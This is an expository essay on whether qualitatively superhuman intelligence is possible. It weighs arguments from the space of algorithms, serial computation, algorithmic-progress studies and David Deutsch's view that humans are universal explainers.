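# Is Qualitatively Superhuman Intelligence Possible? Arguments from the Space of Algorithms and from Serial Computation

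## What "qualitatively superhuman" could mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every kind of thinking. Few people doubt that such an intellect could be fast, since computers already do arithmetic faster than any person. It is much less clear whether it could also be better in kind, meaning that the problems it solves or the ideas it has would differ from ours in more than the time they take.

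*Human-level is not the limit*, an introductory article on AISafety.info, where specialists and volunteers explain the risks of advanced AI, says in a single line that qualitatively superhuman intelligence is possible. It lists advantages that machine minds could gain over human ones. They could fill a warehouse, run much faster, copy themselves, edit their own code and work without rest. They could also explore "a much larger space of algorithms" and end up "qualitatively smarter". The article gives at least a sentence of reasoning for every advantage except this last one.

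Only some copies of the article contain the line. The version that AISafety.info posted on the Effective Altruism Forum has it. AISafety.info's version on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, had it in May 2025, but by April 2026 the line was gone and several other phrases had changed. A copy of *Human-level is not the limit* from June 2026 matches the April 2026 text. None of the copies explains the change, so the missing line does not show that AISafety.info retracted the claim.

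The idea is older than the article. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) wrote in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the website Edge's annual question, that machines might have better computational architectures and learning algorithms than brains do. He called these advantages "qualitative" and thought they were harder to predict than gains in processing power and memory, and possibly more important.

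### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

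Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, compared greater speed with greater numbers in her notes for the session *Superintelligence 5*. Someone who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. Extra people help when a task can be split into parts, but they lose time talking to one another.

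Quality is harder to define. Bostrom's definition uses the word it should explain, as one member of the group complained; he would have preferred "the ability to solve problems of vastly higher complexity". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, objects more broadly that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. Instead, Bostrom compares humans with other animals, and people who have some cognitive ability with people who lack it, such as those with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise or hum a simple tune even with extra time.

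These comparisons convey the idea but leave "qualitatively" imprecise, which can cause confusion. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that an AI with human-level hardware speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent, which fits Bostrom's definition. They later warn that ten gigabytes of storage would let an AI keep a copy of Wikipedia and so be "qualitatively superintelligent", because it would have all human knowledge to hand. By that standard, a person with a downloaded encyclopedia would also come close to qualifying.

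### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that someone can follow without using judgement, such as long division or a knitting pattern. *Algorithm space* is the set of all procedures that could be run. It is infinite and the same for everybody, so the claim about a "larger space" only makes sense if it refers to the procedures that a given brain or machine can finish within its limits on time, memory and reliability.

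In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that makes the notion of an algorithm precise. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of symbol and internal state, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine when given a description of it on the tape. Mathematicians widely accept that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can, although this is a thesis and not a theorem.

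Turing modelled his machine on a clerk with pencil and paper, and a real person can do the clerk's job. Bostrom raised a puzzle about this in an endnote, and the reading group took it up. If a patient person with enough paper can run any algorithm, then that person could eventually do whatever a quality superintelligence does, and it is unclear whether the two differ in anything but speed.

One reply is that following a procedure is different from finding it. A member of the group imagined giving an extremely fast universal computer to a monkey, which knows it wants bananas but has no idea how to use the computer to get them. He expected that he would do better than the monkey, but not well enough to change everything he would want to change. This seems to seriously weaken versions of the puzzle in which humans are merely too slow, because they rest on the unstated assumption that somebody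 else supplies the algorithm.

The ability to run every program is of little use to someone who does not know which one to run. A defender of the puzzle can answer that finding the right program is mechanical too, because one can write out every possible program in order of length and test each one. This works in principle whenever the tester can recognise a good answer, but there are about 10^30 programs of just 100 binary digits, so nobody could get far with it.

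Another member objected that people are too inaccurate to simulate a Turing machine. If a person gets 5% of steps wrong, the chance of completing a hundred steps without error is about 0.6%. Others in the group pointed out that checks can fix this. If the person does each step three times and takes the majority answer, and the errors are independent, the chance rises to about 48%, with three times the work. Errors therefore don't refute the claim that people can run any algorithm, but they do make long runs much more work. A participant who had emulated a Turing machine for a class thought that even a massive team would struggle.

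A third reply is that a faster computer speeds up every task equally, whereas a better method can suddenly make one task feasible without affecting the others. For example, sorting n items takes roughly n² comparisons with a crude method and roughly n log n with a good one, which is about 50,000 times fewer for a million items. This advantage grows with the length of the list, while the advantage from a fixed increase in speed stays the same.

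Even so, speed and quality are hard to tell apart from the outside. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, discusses this in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). If an agent and its surroundings speed up together, only the pace of their interaction changes. If only the agent speeds up, it does more thinking between events, and its decisions usually improve. Someone who sees only the decisions might reasonably call that agent more intelligent.

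### Computable, feasible, and one step after another

A problem is computable if some algorithm solves it in a finite number of steps. It is feasible for a given worker if that worker can finish the steps in the time available. Perfect chess is computable, but it isn't feasible for any computer on earth. The game is finite, so a program simple enough for a student to write could work backwards from every possible ending and find the best move in every position, but it would take too long to run.

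Whether a computation is feasible depends on who or what carries it out. A person who performs one step a second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, completes 288 million steps in forty years. A processor running at two gigahertz, the figure Bostrom used for a modern chip, completes that many clock cycles in about a seventh of a second.

Computations also differ in how many of their steps can happen at the same time. One person adding up a thousand numbers does 999 additions, one after another. Five hundred people can finish in ten rounds if each adds a pair, then half of them add pairs of the results, and so on. They still do 999 additions in total, but the *serial depth*, the number of steps that must happen one after another, has fallen to ten. The *parallel width*, the number of steps under way at once, is 500 in the first round.

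A different calculation starts with a number, squares it, adds one, divides by a fixed hundred-digit prime and keeps the remainder, then repeats this on each result for a thousand rounds. Helpers can split up the multiplication within a round, but nobody can begin round 500 without the answer to round 499. Nobody knows a general way to skip ahead, but that doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. Proving it is a problem for complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by the time, memory and processors they need.

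Bostrom's three forms map fairly well onto these examples. More helpers (collective) reduce the time needed for the sum but do little for the chain. Faster steps (speed) reduce the time for both. Quality can mean finding a better method. If the thousand numbers are 1 through 1,000, someone who notices that the total is 1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2, or 500,500, can get the answer quickly without more helpers or faster steps.

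### Three senses of "superhuman"

With these terms in place, "qualitatively superhuman" splits into three claims, which need separate answers.

1. *Superhuman in principle*: able to do what no human could do even with unlimited time, paper and patience. A goldfish stands in this relation to us over long division. No amount of time will get it to the answer.

2. *Superhuman in practice*: able to do what no human or group of humans could do in any realistic time. Tomorrow's weather forecast is an everyday case. People could do each multiplication by hand, but they would finish long after the weather had passed.

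3. *Superhuman in understanding*: able to reach ideas that people could not grasp even if they were taught them. A dog's owner knows that the vet's appointment is on Thursday week, and no teacher, however patient, can get this across to the dog.

If the first claim is true, so is the second, since a task nobody can do in unlimited time is also one nobody can do in limited time. The second can be true without the first, as the weather forecast shows. The design of an ordinary digital computer all but rules out the first claim, because an idealised clerk who had the program, never died and never ran out of paper would get the same output.

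The second claim can also be true where the third is false. Finding the two prime factors of a 200-digit number can be hopeless for any team working by hand. But once a machine has found them, one person can check them by multiplying them together in a long afternoon, and a schoolchild could understand the answer.

The third could be true even where the first is false, though this is less obvious. The clerk, for example, might carry out every step of a machine's reasoning and write down its conclusion correctly without knowing what the symbols mean, much as someone can copy a letter in a language he cannot read. The physicist David Deutsch denies that people's understanding has such limits, and this claim needs an argument beyond the one about Turing machines.

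Writers often fail to separate these claims. According to *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), people cannot emulate some computer algorithms, while computers can run any algorithm a person uses. The first half is plainly right in practice, but as a statement about principle it contradicts the endnote that started the reading group's puzzle. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, though not necessarily omnipotent. This claim about practice is demanding because it compares the system with a whole organisation rather than one person, but it does not require any idea that people could not learn.

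### The three views

Some people think a larger algorithm space contains much better minds. They start from the brain's tight limits on cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory, as Joe Carlsmith does in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and infer that machines free of those limits could use far better procedures, especially ones with millions of sequential steps. Others think human reasoning is already universal. They argue that a person with enough time and external memory can compute, or on the stronger version understand, anything that any mind can, so machines could only be faster or have more memory. A third group argues that many real tasks are so intractable or unpredictable that even a much better mind would do only a little better than the best methods people already have.

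## The case that a larger space of algorithms holds much better minds

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gives rough figures for the brain's limits. It has about 100 billion neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at no more than a few hundred metres a second, and it has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Machines need not share these limits, but that doesn't explain why they would think better rather than just do more of the same thinking.

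Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave the most detailed explanation. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, mainly wanted to know whether an AI that redesigns itself would improve faster and faster or soon run out of improvements. That depends on whether much better designs exist. His argument, which Bostrom shares in outline, goes roughly like this:

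1. Every mind we know of runs on tissue that is slow and noisy, has to fit inside a skull, and is very hard to rewrite.
2. Evolution could only try designs that such tissue can run, and could only reach them through small changes that each paid off at once.
3. Machines do not have these limits.
4. So machines can use designs that no brain could run and that evolution could not have reached.
5. Some of these designs think much better than the human brain does, and people or machines can find them.

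The claims about evolution are fairly well supported. By a standard formula, a mutation that gives its bearers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population, and in a population of 100,000 this takes about 768 generations. If another mutation only helps animals that already carry the first one, evolution can't favour it until the first is common. Yudkowsky gives the freely rotating wheel as an example of a design that this process nearly always misses. Wheels are efficient, and one of the most heavily optimised molecules in biology contains one. But almost no animal has any, because half a wheel is useless and evolution, unlike an engineer, can't imagine the whole wheel before building any of it.

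Yudkowsky doubts that head size was what limited human intelligence in recent times. Big heads make childbirth difficult, but some people have unusually big heads without harm to their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

Most of the disagreement is about the last claim, that some of the newly usable designs are much better and that somebody can find them. Yudkowsky argues that the brain's methods are probably no closer to the best possible software than its neurons are to the best possible hardware. He points out that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although by a crude estimate the brain performs 10^16 operations a second. This shows that the brain wastes nearly all its power on a task evolution never prepared it for, but not that it wastes as much on everything. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, examined perhaps two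 moves a second and still played competitively against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which examined many millions. Yudkowsky would reply that evolution didn't prepare us for science either, since our brains adapted mainly to understanding and outwitting other people. That seems right to me, but nobody knows whether the brain uses its power as poorly in science as in multiplication, or about as well as in chess.

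Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reached a similar conclusion from research on human experts. According to this research, experts are good at recognising what kind of situation they are in and simulating in their heads what would happen next. Sotala argues that AI could do both better than people. He accepts that the world is only partly predictable, but argues that this does not mean humans are close to the limit of prediction.

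Sotala's best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament, the Good Judgement Project. Participants estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch, and the organisers called the top performers superforecasters. On an error scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5, the superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants. They also predicted events 300 days away better than the others predicted events 100 days away. Most had no special knowledge of the topics, and Sotala credits much of their success to technique, such as breaking a question into the things that would have to happen for the answer to be yes. This suggests that better procedures can help a great deal even without any change to the brain. But the superforecasters were the best of a large group, so some of the gap probably reflects their personal traits rather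 than their technique.

### Why Yudkowsky puts better designs first

Yudkowsky expects the least from adding more minds, more from making minds bigger or faster, and the most from designing them better. He doesn't state this ranking in one place, but his discussions of population, size, speed and design together imply it.

Yudkowsky's example of the effect of adding more brains is a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov played against the world over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated them. The crowd played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky notes that 5,000 brains with about 10^18 connections between neurons in total lost to one brain with about 10^14. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussion forum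 during the game, and conceded that this substantially weakens the example.

Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in science, where he thinks an extra decade adds much more than extra researchers do. One possible explanation is that people have to explain their ideas in words, and every newcomer needs years of schooling. AIs could avoid both problems by copying a trained mind, so extra copies of an AI may add more than extra people do. Yudkowsky also considers a more charitable explanation, that discoveries have to build on earlier discoveries, so extra researchers have to wait. If this is the main reason, copies of an AI would have to wait too.

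He thinks speed helps more, but that sped-up humans still would not count as superintelligent. He notes that the dominant species on earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. Faster thinking also helps little when researchers spend their time waiting for equipment, as astronomers do for telescopes.

He feels least sure about size. In 2013 he wrote that better hardware usually contributed less to AI than better software did. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found weak evidence that extra computing power had contributed more to progress in language models since 2014 than better algorithms had. The paper suggests that this is partly because companies increased their spending on hardware so quickly.

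He again uses chess to show the value of design. Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second and was rated around 2,700. Deep Rybka 3, a later program on an ordinary desktop processor, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. A lead of 500 rating points means winning about 95% of the available points, so the later program seems to have played much better with a fifth of the computing speed. However, the comparison overstates the software's advantage, because Deep Blue did most of its searching on hundreds of chips built specially for chess, and the figure of 11.8 billion leaves them out.

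The ranking also treats several factors as separate when they work together. Yudkowsky gives a business example in which paying a million dollars for an idea that improves everything by 1% is foolish for a company worth ten million dollars but very profitable for one worth a billion. Similarly, better algorithms and bigger computers each make the other more useful. If this effect is strong, it makes little sense to ask which of the two matters more.

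### From a larger set to a better best member

Adding options to a list can't make the best option worse. Yudkowsky uses this kind of reasoning to argue that a builder who can run a billion sequential operations per second should need fewer total operations to build a general intelligence than one who can run only a hundred per second.

This argument works only if a designer can gain the added options without giving anything up. Jacob Cannell (2023), an engineer who has worked on neural networks and graphics chips, disputes this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He points out that a large modern chip has nearly 100 billion transistors, and that a program that does one thing at a time leaves almost all of them idle. A designer who wants long chains of steps therefore has to do less in parallel. Also, a machine can use the brain's own design only if it is powerful enough to run it.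 Until then, the machine's options differ from the brain's rather than adding to them.

Even when the list is longer, the gain can be anything from negligible to enormous, depending on how quality varies among the designs. Suppose each design's quality is an independent random draw, and a searcher who could once try a million designs can now try a trillion.

| How quality varies | Expected best of a million | Expected best of a trillion |
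|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999999 |
| Bell curve | 4.9 standard deviations above average | 7.1 standard deviations above average |
| Pareto distribution, exponent 2, minimum 1 | about 1,800 | about 1.8 million |

If quality has a ceiling, as in the top row, the extra draws add almost nothing. If quality follows a bell curve, they help a little. On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best score would rise only from about 173 to about 207, because the expected best score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

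A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare. With an exponent of 2, one draw in a hundred exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds 1,000. The expected value of the best draw then grows with the square root of the number of draws, so taking a million times as many draws makes it a thousand times larger. Anyone who infers much better minds from a larger space of algorithms is therefore assuming something like a heavy tail, usually without saying so.

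The answer also depends on the units. If we score the same Pareto designs by the logarithm of their quality, the best score only doubles, from about 3 to about 6. To call one mind "much better" than another, we need to say what we are measuring, such as how many diseases it can cure in a year. Nobody knows how that quantity is distributed across possible minds.

Independent draws are also a poor model of how people design things. Engineers modify designs that already work, which is far more efficient than guessing because a random string of letters is almost never a working program. But this means they mostly look at close relatives of existing designs. A trillion variants of one design cover much less of the space than a trillion independent draws would, and the best design may be unlike any that engineers try.

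A searcher also has to recognise a good design. This is easy for a sorting program but takes far more resources for a mind, which may need months of training before anyone can test it. If the tests are unreliable, a longer search will increasingly pick out designs that are merely good at passing them. The table shows how much depends on the shape of the distribution, but not what the shape is. To estimate the shape, it is more useful to look at what people have gained from better algorithms so far.

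### How much better algorithms have helped

For ordinary computing problems, the gains from better algorithms vary widely. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used textbooks and research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms. A family is all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They measured improvement by how many steps each method needs in the worst case. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform what people could compute. For problems with a billion items, 43% had improved at least as fast as computer hardware.

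A few huge gains among many small ones look more like a heavy tail than a bell curve. But these figures compare different problems, not different designs for the same problem. They would support the case for much better minds only if thinking is one of the problems with a lot of room for improvement, and the survey can't show whether it is.

Machines can find better algorithms even for problems that people have studied closely. The schoolbook method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google DeepMind system of the same name found one that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. In this system, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the starting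 point for further changes.

Nobody had improved on Strassen's method for this case in 56 years, so the discovery was superhuman in a narrow, practical sense. The gain is small, though. When programs apply the new method repeatedly to blocks of a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, they need about 10% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method, which itself needs about 74% fewer than the schoolbook method. Anyone can check the new method with ordinary algebra, so it doesn't support the idea that machines will find things people can't understand.

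The most relevant measurements are of AI itself. Researchers often express progress as a *compute-equivalent gain*. If a new method needs 10 units of computation to do what an old one did with 1,000, the gain is a hundredfold. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where this gain came from.

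They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones to see how much more computation it then needed. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. The gains from separate components also overlapped. If they had not, the modern design would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was common before Transformers, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient when measured.

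They then trained networks of different sizes, up to 29 million adjustable parameters for the Transformers. The advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold when both networks had to reach a modest accuracy to 29-fold when they had to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold for computing budgets typical of 2017. By extending their results to 2023 budgets and adding some estimates from other research, they account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more training text contributes another factor of 3.7. Because these gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two together make up 88% of the total.

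These totals are uncertain because they extend trends from networks thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023. They also depend on the starting point. The gain grows year after year as budgets rise if it is measured from the LSTM, but there may be almost no gain over the same years if it is measured from the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument that the original figure of 22,000 overstates progress about tenfold.

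Still, the finding that the gain depends on scale seems important to the case for better minds, partly because it supports the claim that new hardware makes new designs worth using. The Transformer has only a modest advantage on a small computer, and Ho and colleagues note that older designs can be more efficient there. A researcher who had only small computers might reasonably have ignored the design that later turned out to be hundreds of times better.

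But the same finding makes it less likely that an AI could become far more intelligent just by inventing better algorithms for its existing computers. If most of the gain from a new design appears only with more computation, progress in algorithms will slow when hardware stops growing. The small changes that helped at every scale added up to less than a factor of ten.

The switch to Transformers also fits poorly with the expectation that the best new designs will use very long chains of steps. An LSTM reads a text one word after another, while a Transformer can process all the words of a training text in parallel, so the biggest measured improvement came from a design with less serial depth. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, not hours, so the improvement isn't just a result of parallel hardware running Transformers faster.

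### Cannell's objection: brains may already be close to the best

Cannell accepts that better designs than the brain may exist, but thinks that enormous, sudden improvements in software are unlikely. He relies on the idea of a *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. For example, a heavier car is safer but uses more fuel. Engineers in a young field can improve everything at once because their designs are far from the frontier, but as the field matures they mostly have to trade one advantage for another.

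Cannell's main example is video games. Every few years a new generation of hardware appeared, and programmers such as John Carmack soon worked out nearly everything it could do. After that, cleverness helped little. No programmer, however brilliant, could run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari console. Cannell infers that people don't need decades to exhaust what a new kind of hardware allows, so a smarter programmer would find little that they had missed.

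He makes a similar argument about brains. Evolution has worked on networks of neurons for about half a billion years, and several distantly related groups of animals have evolved similar solutions. AI researchers then arrived at something similar on very different hardware. He would expect somebody to have found signs of a radically better approach if one existed, and he counts each further year of smooth progress as evidence that such an approach is hard to find or doesn't exist.

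Cannell and Yudkowsky also disagree about energy, although their arithmetic nearly matches. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature. Yudkowsky calculated that the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at room temperature. If the brain's connections pass on about 10^14 signals a second, that is 70 million erasures per signal, so a brain a million times more efficient would still have enough energy for about 70 per signal. Cannell uses slightly different figures and gets a similar result, about one electronvolt per signal for such a brain. He thinks this is too little to send signals reliably, because the minimum assumes ideal conditions and a signal between neurons does more work than flipping a bit.

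This seems a good reason to doubt that anyone could build ordinary hardware a million times as efficient as the brain. It is much weaker evidence about algorithms, because a brain could waste no energy on its signals and still send the wrong ones for the problem at hand. In a passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky claims that the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical best. Neither of them has measured this, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present.

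The example of video games can also support the other side. Cannell says that each new generation of hardware partly reset the frontier, because programmers could use algorithms that had been too slow before. By the same reasoning, the brain's limits show only what brains can do, just as the Atari's limits show only what an Atari can do. The animals whose brains evolved similar solutions were all constrained to build them from neurons. Their similarity suggests that evolution found good designs for neurons, which is consistent with much better minds being possible.

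The success of brain-like networks on computer chips is harder to explain away, since chips do not share those constraints. But researchers borrowed from brains from the start, so they did not arrive at these networks independently. Their search has also lasted only a few decades, and much of the hardware they now use was built for existing methods, so a very different design would have to outperform those methods on chips made for them.

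Cannell's argument is strongest as an argument about speed. He mainly argues against the idea that an AI could become vastly more capable within days or hours, which he calls possible but unlikely. He also says he doesn't think the brain is perfectly optimised for intelligence. Someone could accept nearly everything he says about sudden jumps and still expect machines to have much better designs after decades of new hardware and gradual work.

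His own estimates leave some room for better software, at least up to the level of the brain. He puts the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up at the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 operations, and the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at about 10^25. GPT-4 was clearly less capable than an educated adult in many ways, so the brain seems to have made better use of a similar or smaller amount of computation.

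How far software could go beyond the brain is much less certain. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought tried to estimate this by starting from human learning and considering how an artificial learner might do better. He concluded that software could still become more efficient by several factors of ten. The estimate depends heavily on judgement, because nobody has yet built a general learner far more efficient than a person to compare against.

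## The view that human reasoning is already universal

A machine that learns far more efficiently than people might still learn only what people could learn with more time. David Deutsch thinks this is true of every possible machine. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as *universal explainers*, able to explain anything that has an explanation. He guesses that any genuine AI would also be a universal explainer, and therefore a person rather than a higher kind of being.

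*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, starts from Deutsch's reply to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we only lack speed and memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no amount of equipment would help, Rees is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch thinks is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

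Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 episode of his podcast, asked him why AIs would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch's answer goes roughly like this:

1. A brain can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. If some kind of thought needs a special part of the brain, that part can only work by computing which signals to send. An artificial part could compute the same signals for a brain that lacks it.
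4. So hardware puts no concept permanently out of reach. The rest is software, which people can change by learning.

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan holds a similar view. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he points out that, with the patience to swap floppy disks all day, he could program his 1988 Amiga to do anything his 2008 iMac did except respond to outside events in real time. He suspects the same is true of minds. Aliens with a billion-year head start would know a great deal that we don't, but he thinks we could understand it with enough patience and "a very large notebook."

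A version of the view that circulates on LessWrong adds that somewhere between honeybees and people, brains became able to handle language, mathematics and abstract ideas of any sort, and that this was a difference in kind. On this view, a mind that can already learn anything has no further threshold to cross, so a superintelligence would differ from us only in degree, with more speed, memory and attention. An ordinary person would be closer to the best possible mind than to a honeybee.

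In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, Deutsch gave a reason to expect such a threshold. Nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will need. In 1900, hardly anyone would have guessed that uranium could be used to generate electricity, yet a machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch infers that a mind with any fixed limit on its ideas will eventually get stuck. People have not got stuck so far, which is some evidence that we have no such limit, though a few centuries of science would look the same if the limit were still far off.

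### Running a program and understanding an explanation

These arguments involve two claims that people often confuse. *Computational universality* is the claim that a person can carry out any program. *Explanatory universality* is the claim that a person can understand any explanation. Turing's work supports computational universality, but it doesn't concern explanations.

Deutsch separates the claim about running programs from the claim about understanding, as a participant in the forum discussion pointed out. He discusses speed and memory separately from possible "qualitative" limits, which would be unnecessary if running programs were enough for understanding. Egan argues from computers to minds by analogy, and says only that he suspects the analogy holds.

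A person who can run every program may still not understand everything those programs do. Even if understanding is something a program does, and a person can run the program of a mind that understands, a clerk who carries out a machine's reasoning on paper need not know what any of the symbols mean. Another participant said that with an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could probably compute a certain value of the Ackermann function, which grows faster than almost any function people meet in practice, but he did not think this would help him understand the result. He also said he understood some things without computing them, because he could form opinions about them and fit them into his picture of the world.

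So explanatory universality needs support of its own, and most of the objections are to this claim.

### An ant with endless notebooks

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern thinks that belonging to the same computational class as an AI in theory gives us no reason to expect to understand what it does, because we lack the unlimited time and space of an ideal Turing machine. Gwern compares people to an ant that, given galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to fill them, could perhaps understand human civilisation. No such ant has ever existed or ever will, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

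The usual answer is that nobody can teach an ant to keep a notebook. An ant's neurons might be able to run any program if somebody could rewire them, but an ant cannot learn to follow arbitrary instructions. People can, and they also invented the idea of doing so. Gwern asks in passing how the ant came to make good use of its notebooks, whereas we know that people worked out how to use theirs by themselves.

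This is a good answer to the comparison with ants, but it doesn't answer the point about time. Thomas Griffiths (2020) notes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that everything a person learns has to fit into less than a million hours. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on over 400 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Griffiths estimates that a person speaking nonstop would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. An explanation that long is useless to any one person. People can divide it among themselves and pass on summaries, as scientists do, but then each of them understands only a part or a summary.

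Deutsch's own remarks about apes raise a harder problem. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, although installing it would take intricate changes to individual neurons. So on his view, an ape has good enough hardware but could never acquire a human mind by learning. Likewise, a human brain might be able to run a program that would understand more than we do but that no human could reach by study or thought. Deutsch would reply that people, unlike apes, can reach any such program by creating knowledge. That may be right, but it restates explanatory universality rather than arguing for it.

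### Where the understanding would be

Defenders of universality often quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. A participant in the forum discussion thought this supported the other side, because the understanding would belong to the man and pencil together. He compared it with the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese questions in Chinese. However good his answers are, he still doesn't understand Chinese, even if the whole system does.

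According to the same participant, Einstein used his pencil differently. It helped him remember and check his steps, but he kept the important results in his head, where he could reason with them further. A person understands an explanation if he can use the idea on a new problem without his notes. Most of what we learn with paper meets this test, but a simulation of a brain worked out by hand over a billion years would not.

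Whether every explanation could pass depends partly on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Some ideas seem to require holding several things in mind together. One person who lost much of this capacity in a stroke could still handle simple problems but lost track as soon as a problem had a second level. About two weeks into recovery, the same person reinvented the idea of making a list and suddenly felt enormously smarter. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a moderate difference in memory can put whole kinds of problem out of reach, and that a very simple aid can bring some of them back within reach.

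People also get around the limit on working memory by compressing ideas. A mathematician who has studied groups, a kind of algebraic structure, can think of a group as a single object rather than a set with an operation and several rules. If every explanation breaks down into pieces that a person can compress this way, working memory affects only how long learning takes.

Some facts do not seem to compress at all. Griffiths gives the example of Rubik's cube, which can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves. The shortest solutions have little structure and amount to an enormous lookup table that no person could memorise. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. It isn't clear that a machine with the table understands anything that a person with the booklet does not, since the table may contain nothing more to understand.

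The same doubt applies to an argument in Roman Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A neural network might decide on a loan by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. Listing all hundred weights would give a useless explanation, and listing only the top two would give an inaccurate one. Yampolskiy adds a proof that no method can shorten every possible description without losing information, because there are fewer short descriptions than long ones. This seems right, but he accepts that another AI would face the same problem. A decision that nobody can summarise has no good explanation, and the claim that humans are universal explainers covers only explanations that exist.

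An explanation would really count against Deutsch if it had enough structure for a larger mind to use it on new problems, but consisted of perhaps a thousand parts that make sense only together. Nobody has produced a clear example, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because only humans have looked.

### Which people are universal

Patel asked Deutsch whether the claim that people can understand anything applies to everyone. He cited a survey of adult literacy in which, by his account, 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level and could not find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing, as Deutsch did.

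Deutsch answered yes in principle. He thinks that, except in people with brain damage, the difference is in software, meaning knowledge, interests and culture. His example was Brett Hall, a writer who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, though nothing in his brain prevents him from learning it. *Universality and IQ*, a podcast episode about the dispute, reports that Hall concludes that universality makes everyone equally intelligent, in the sense of having an equal capacity to learn.

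Patel objected that identical twins who grew up in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some unknown trait that the twins share, and so treat them alike. This is possible, but only if parents in different families reliably detect a trait that researchers have failed to find.

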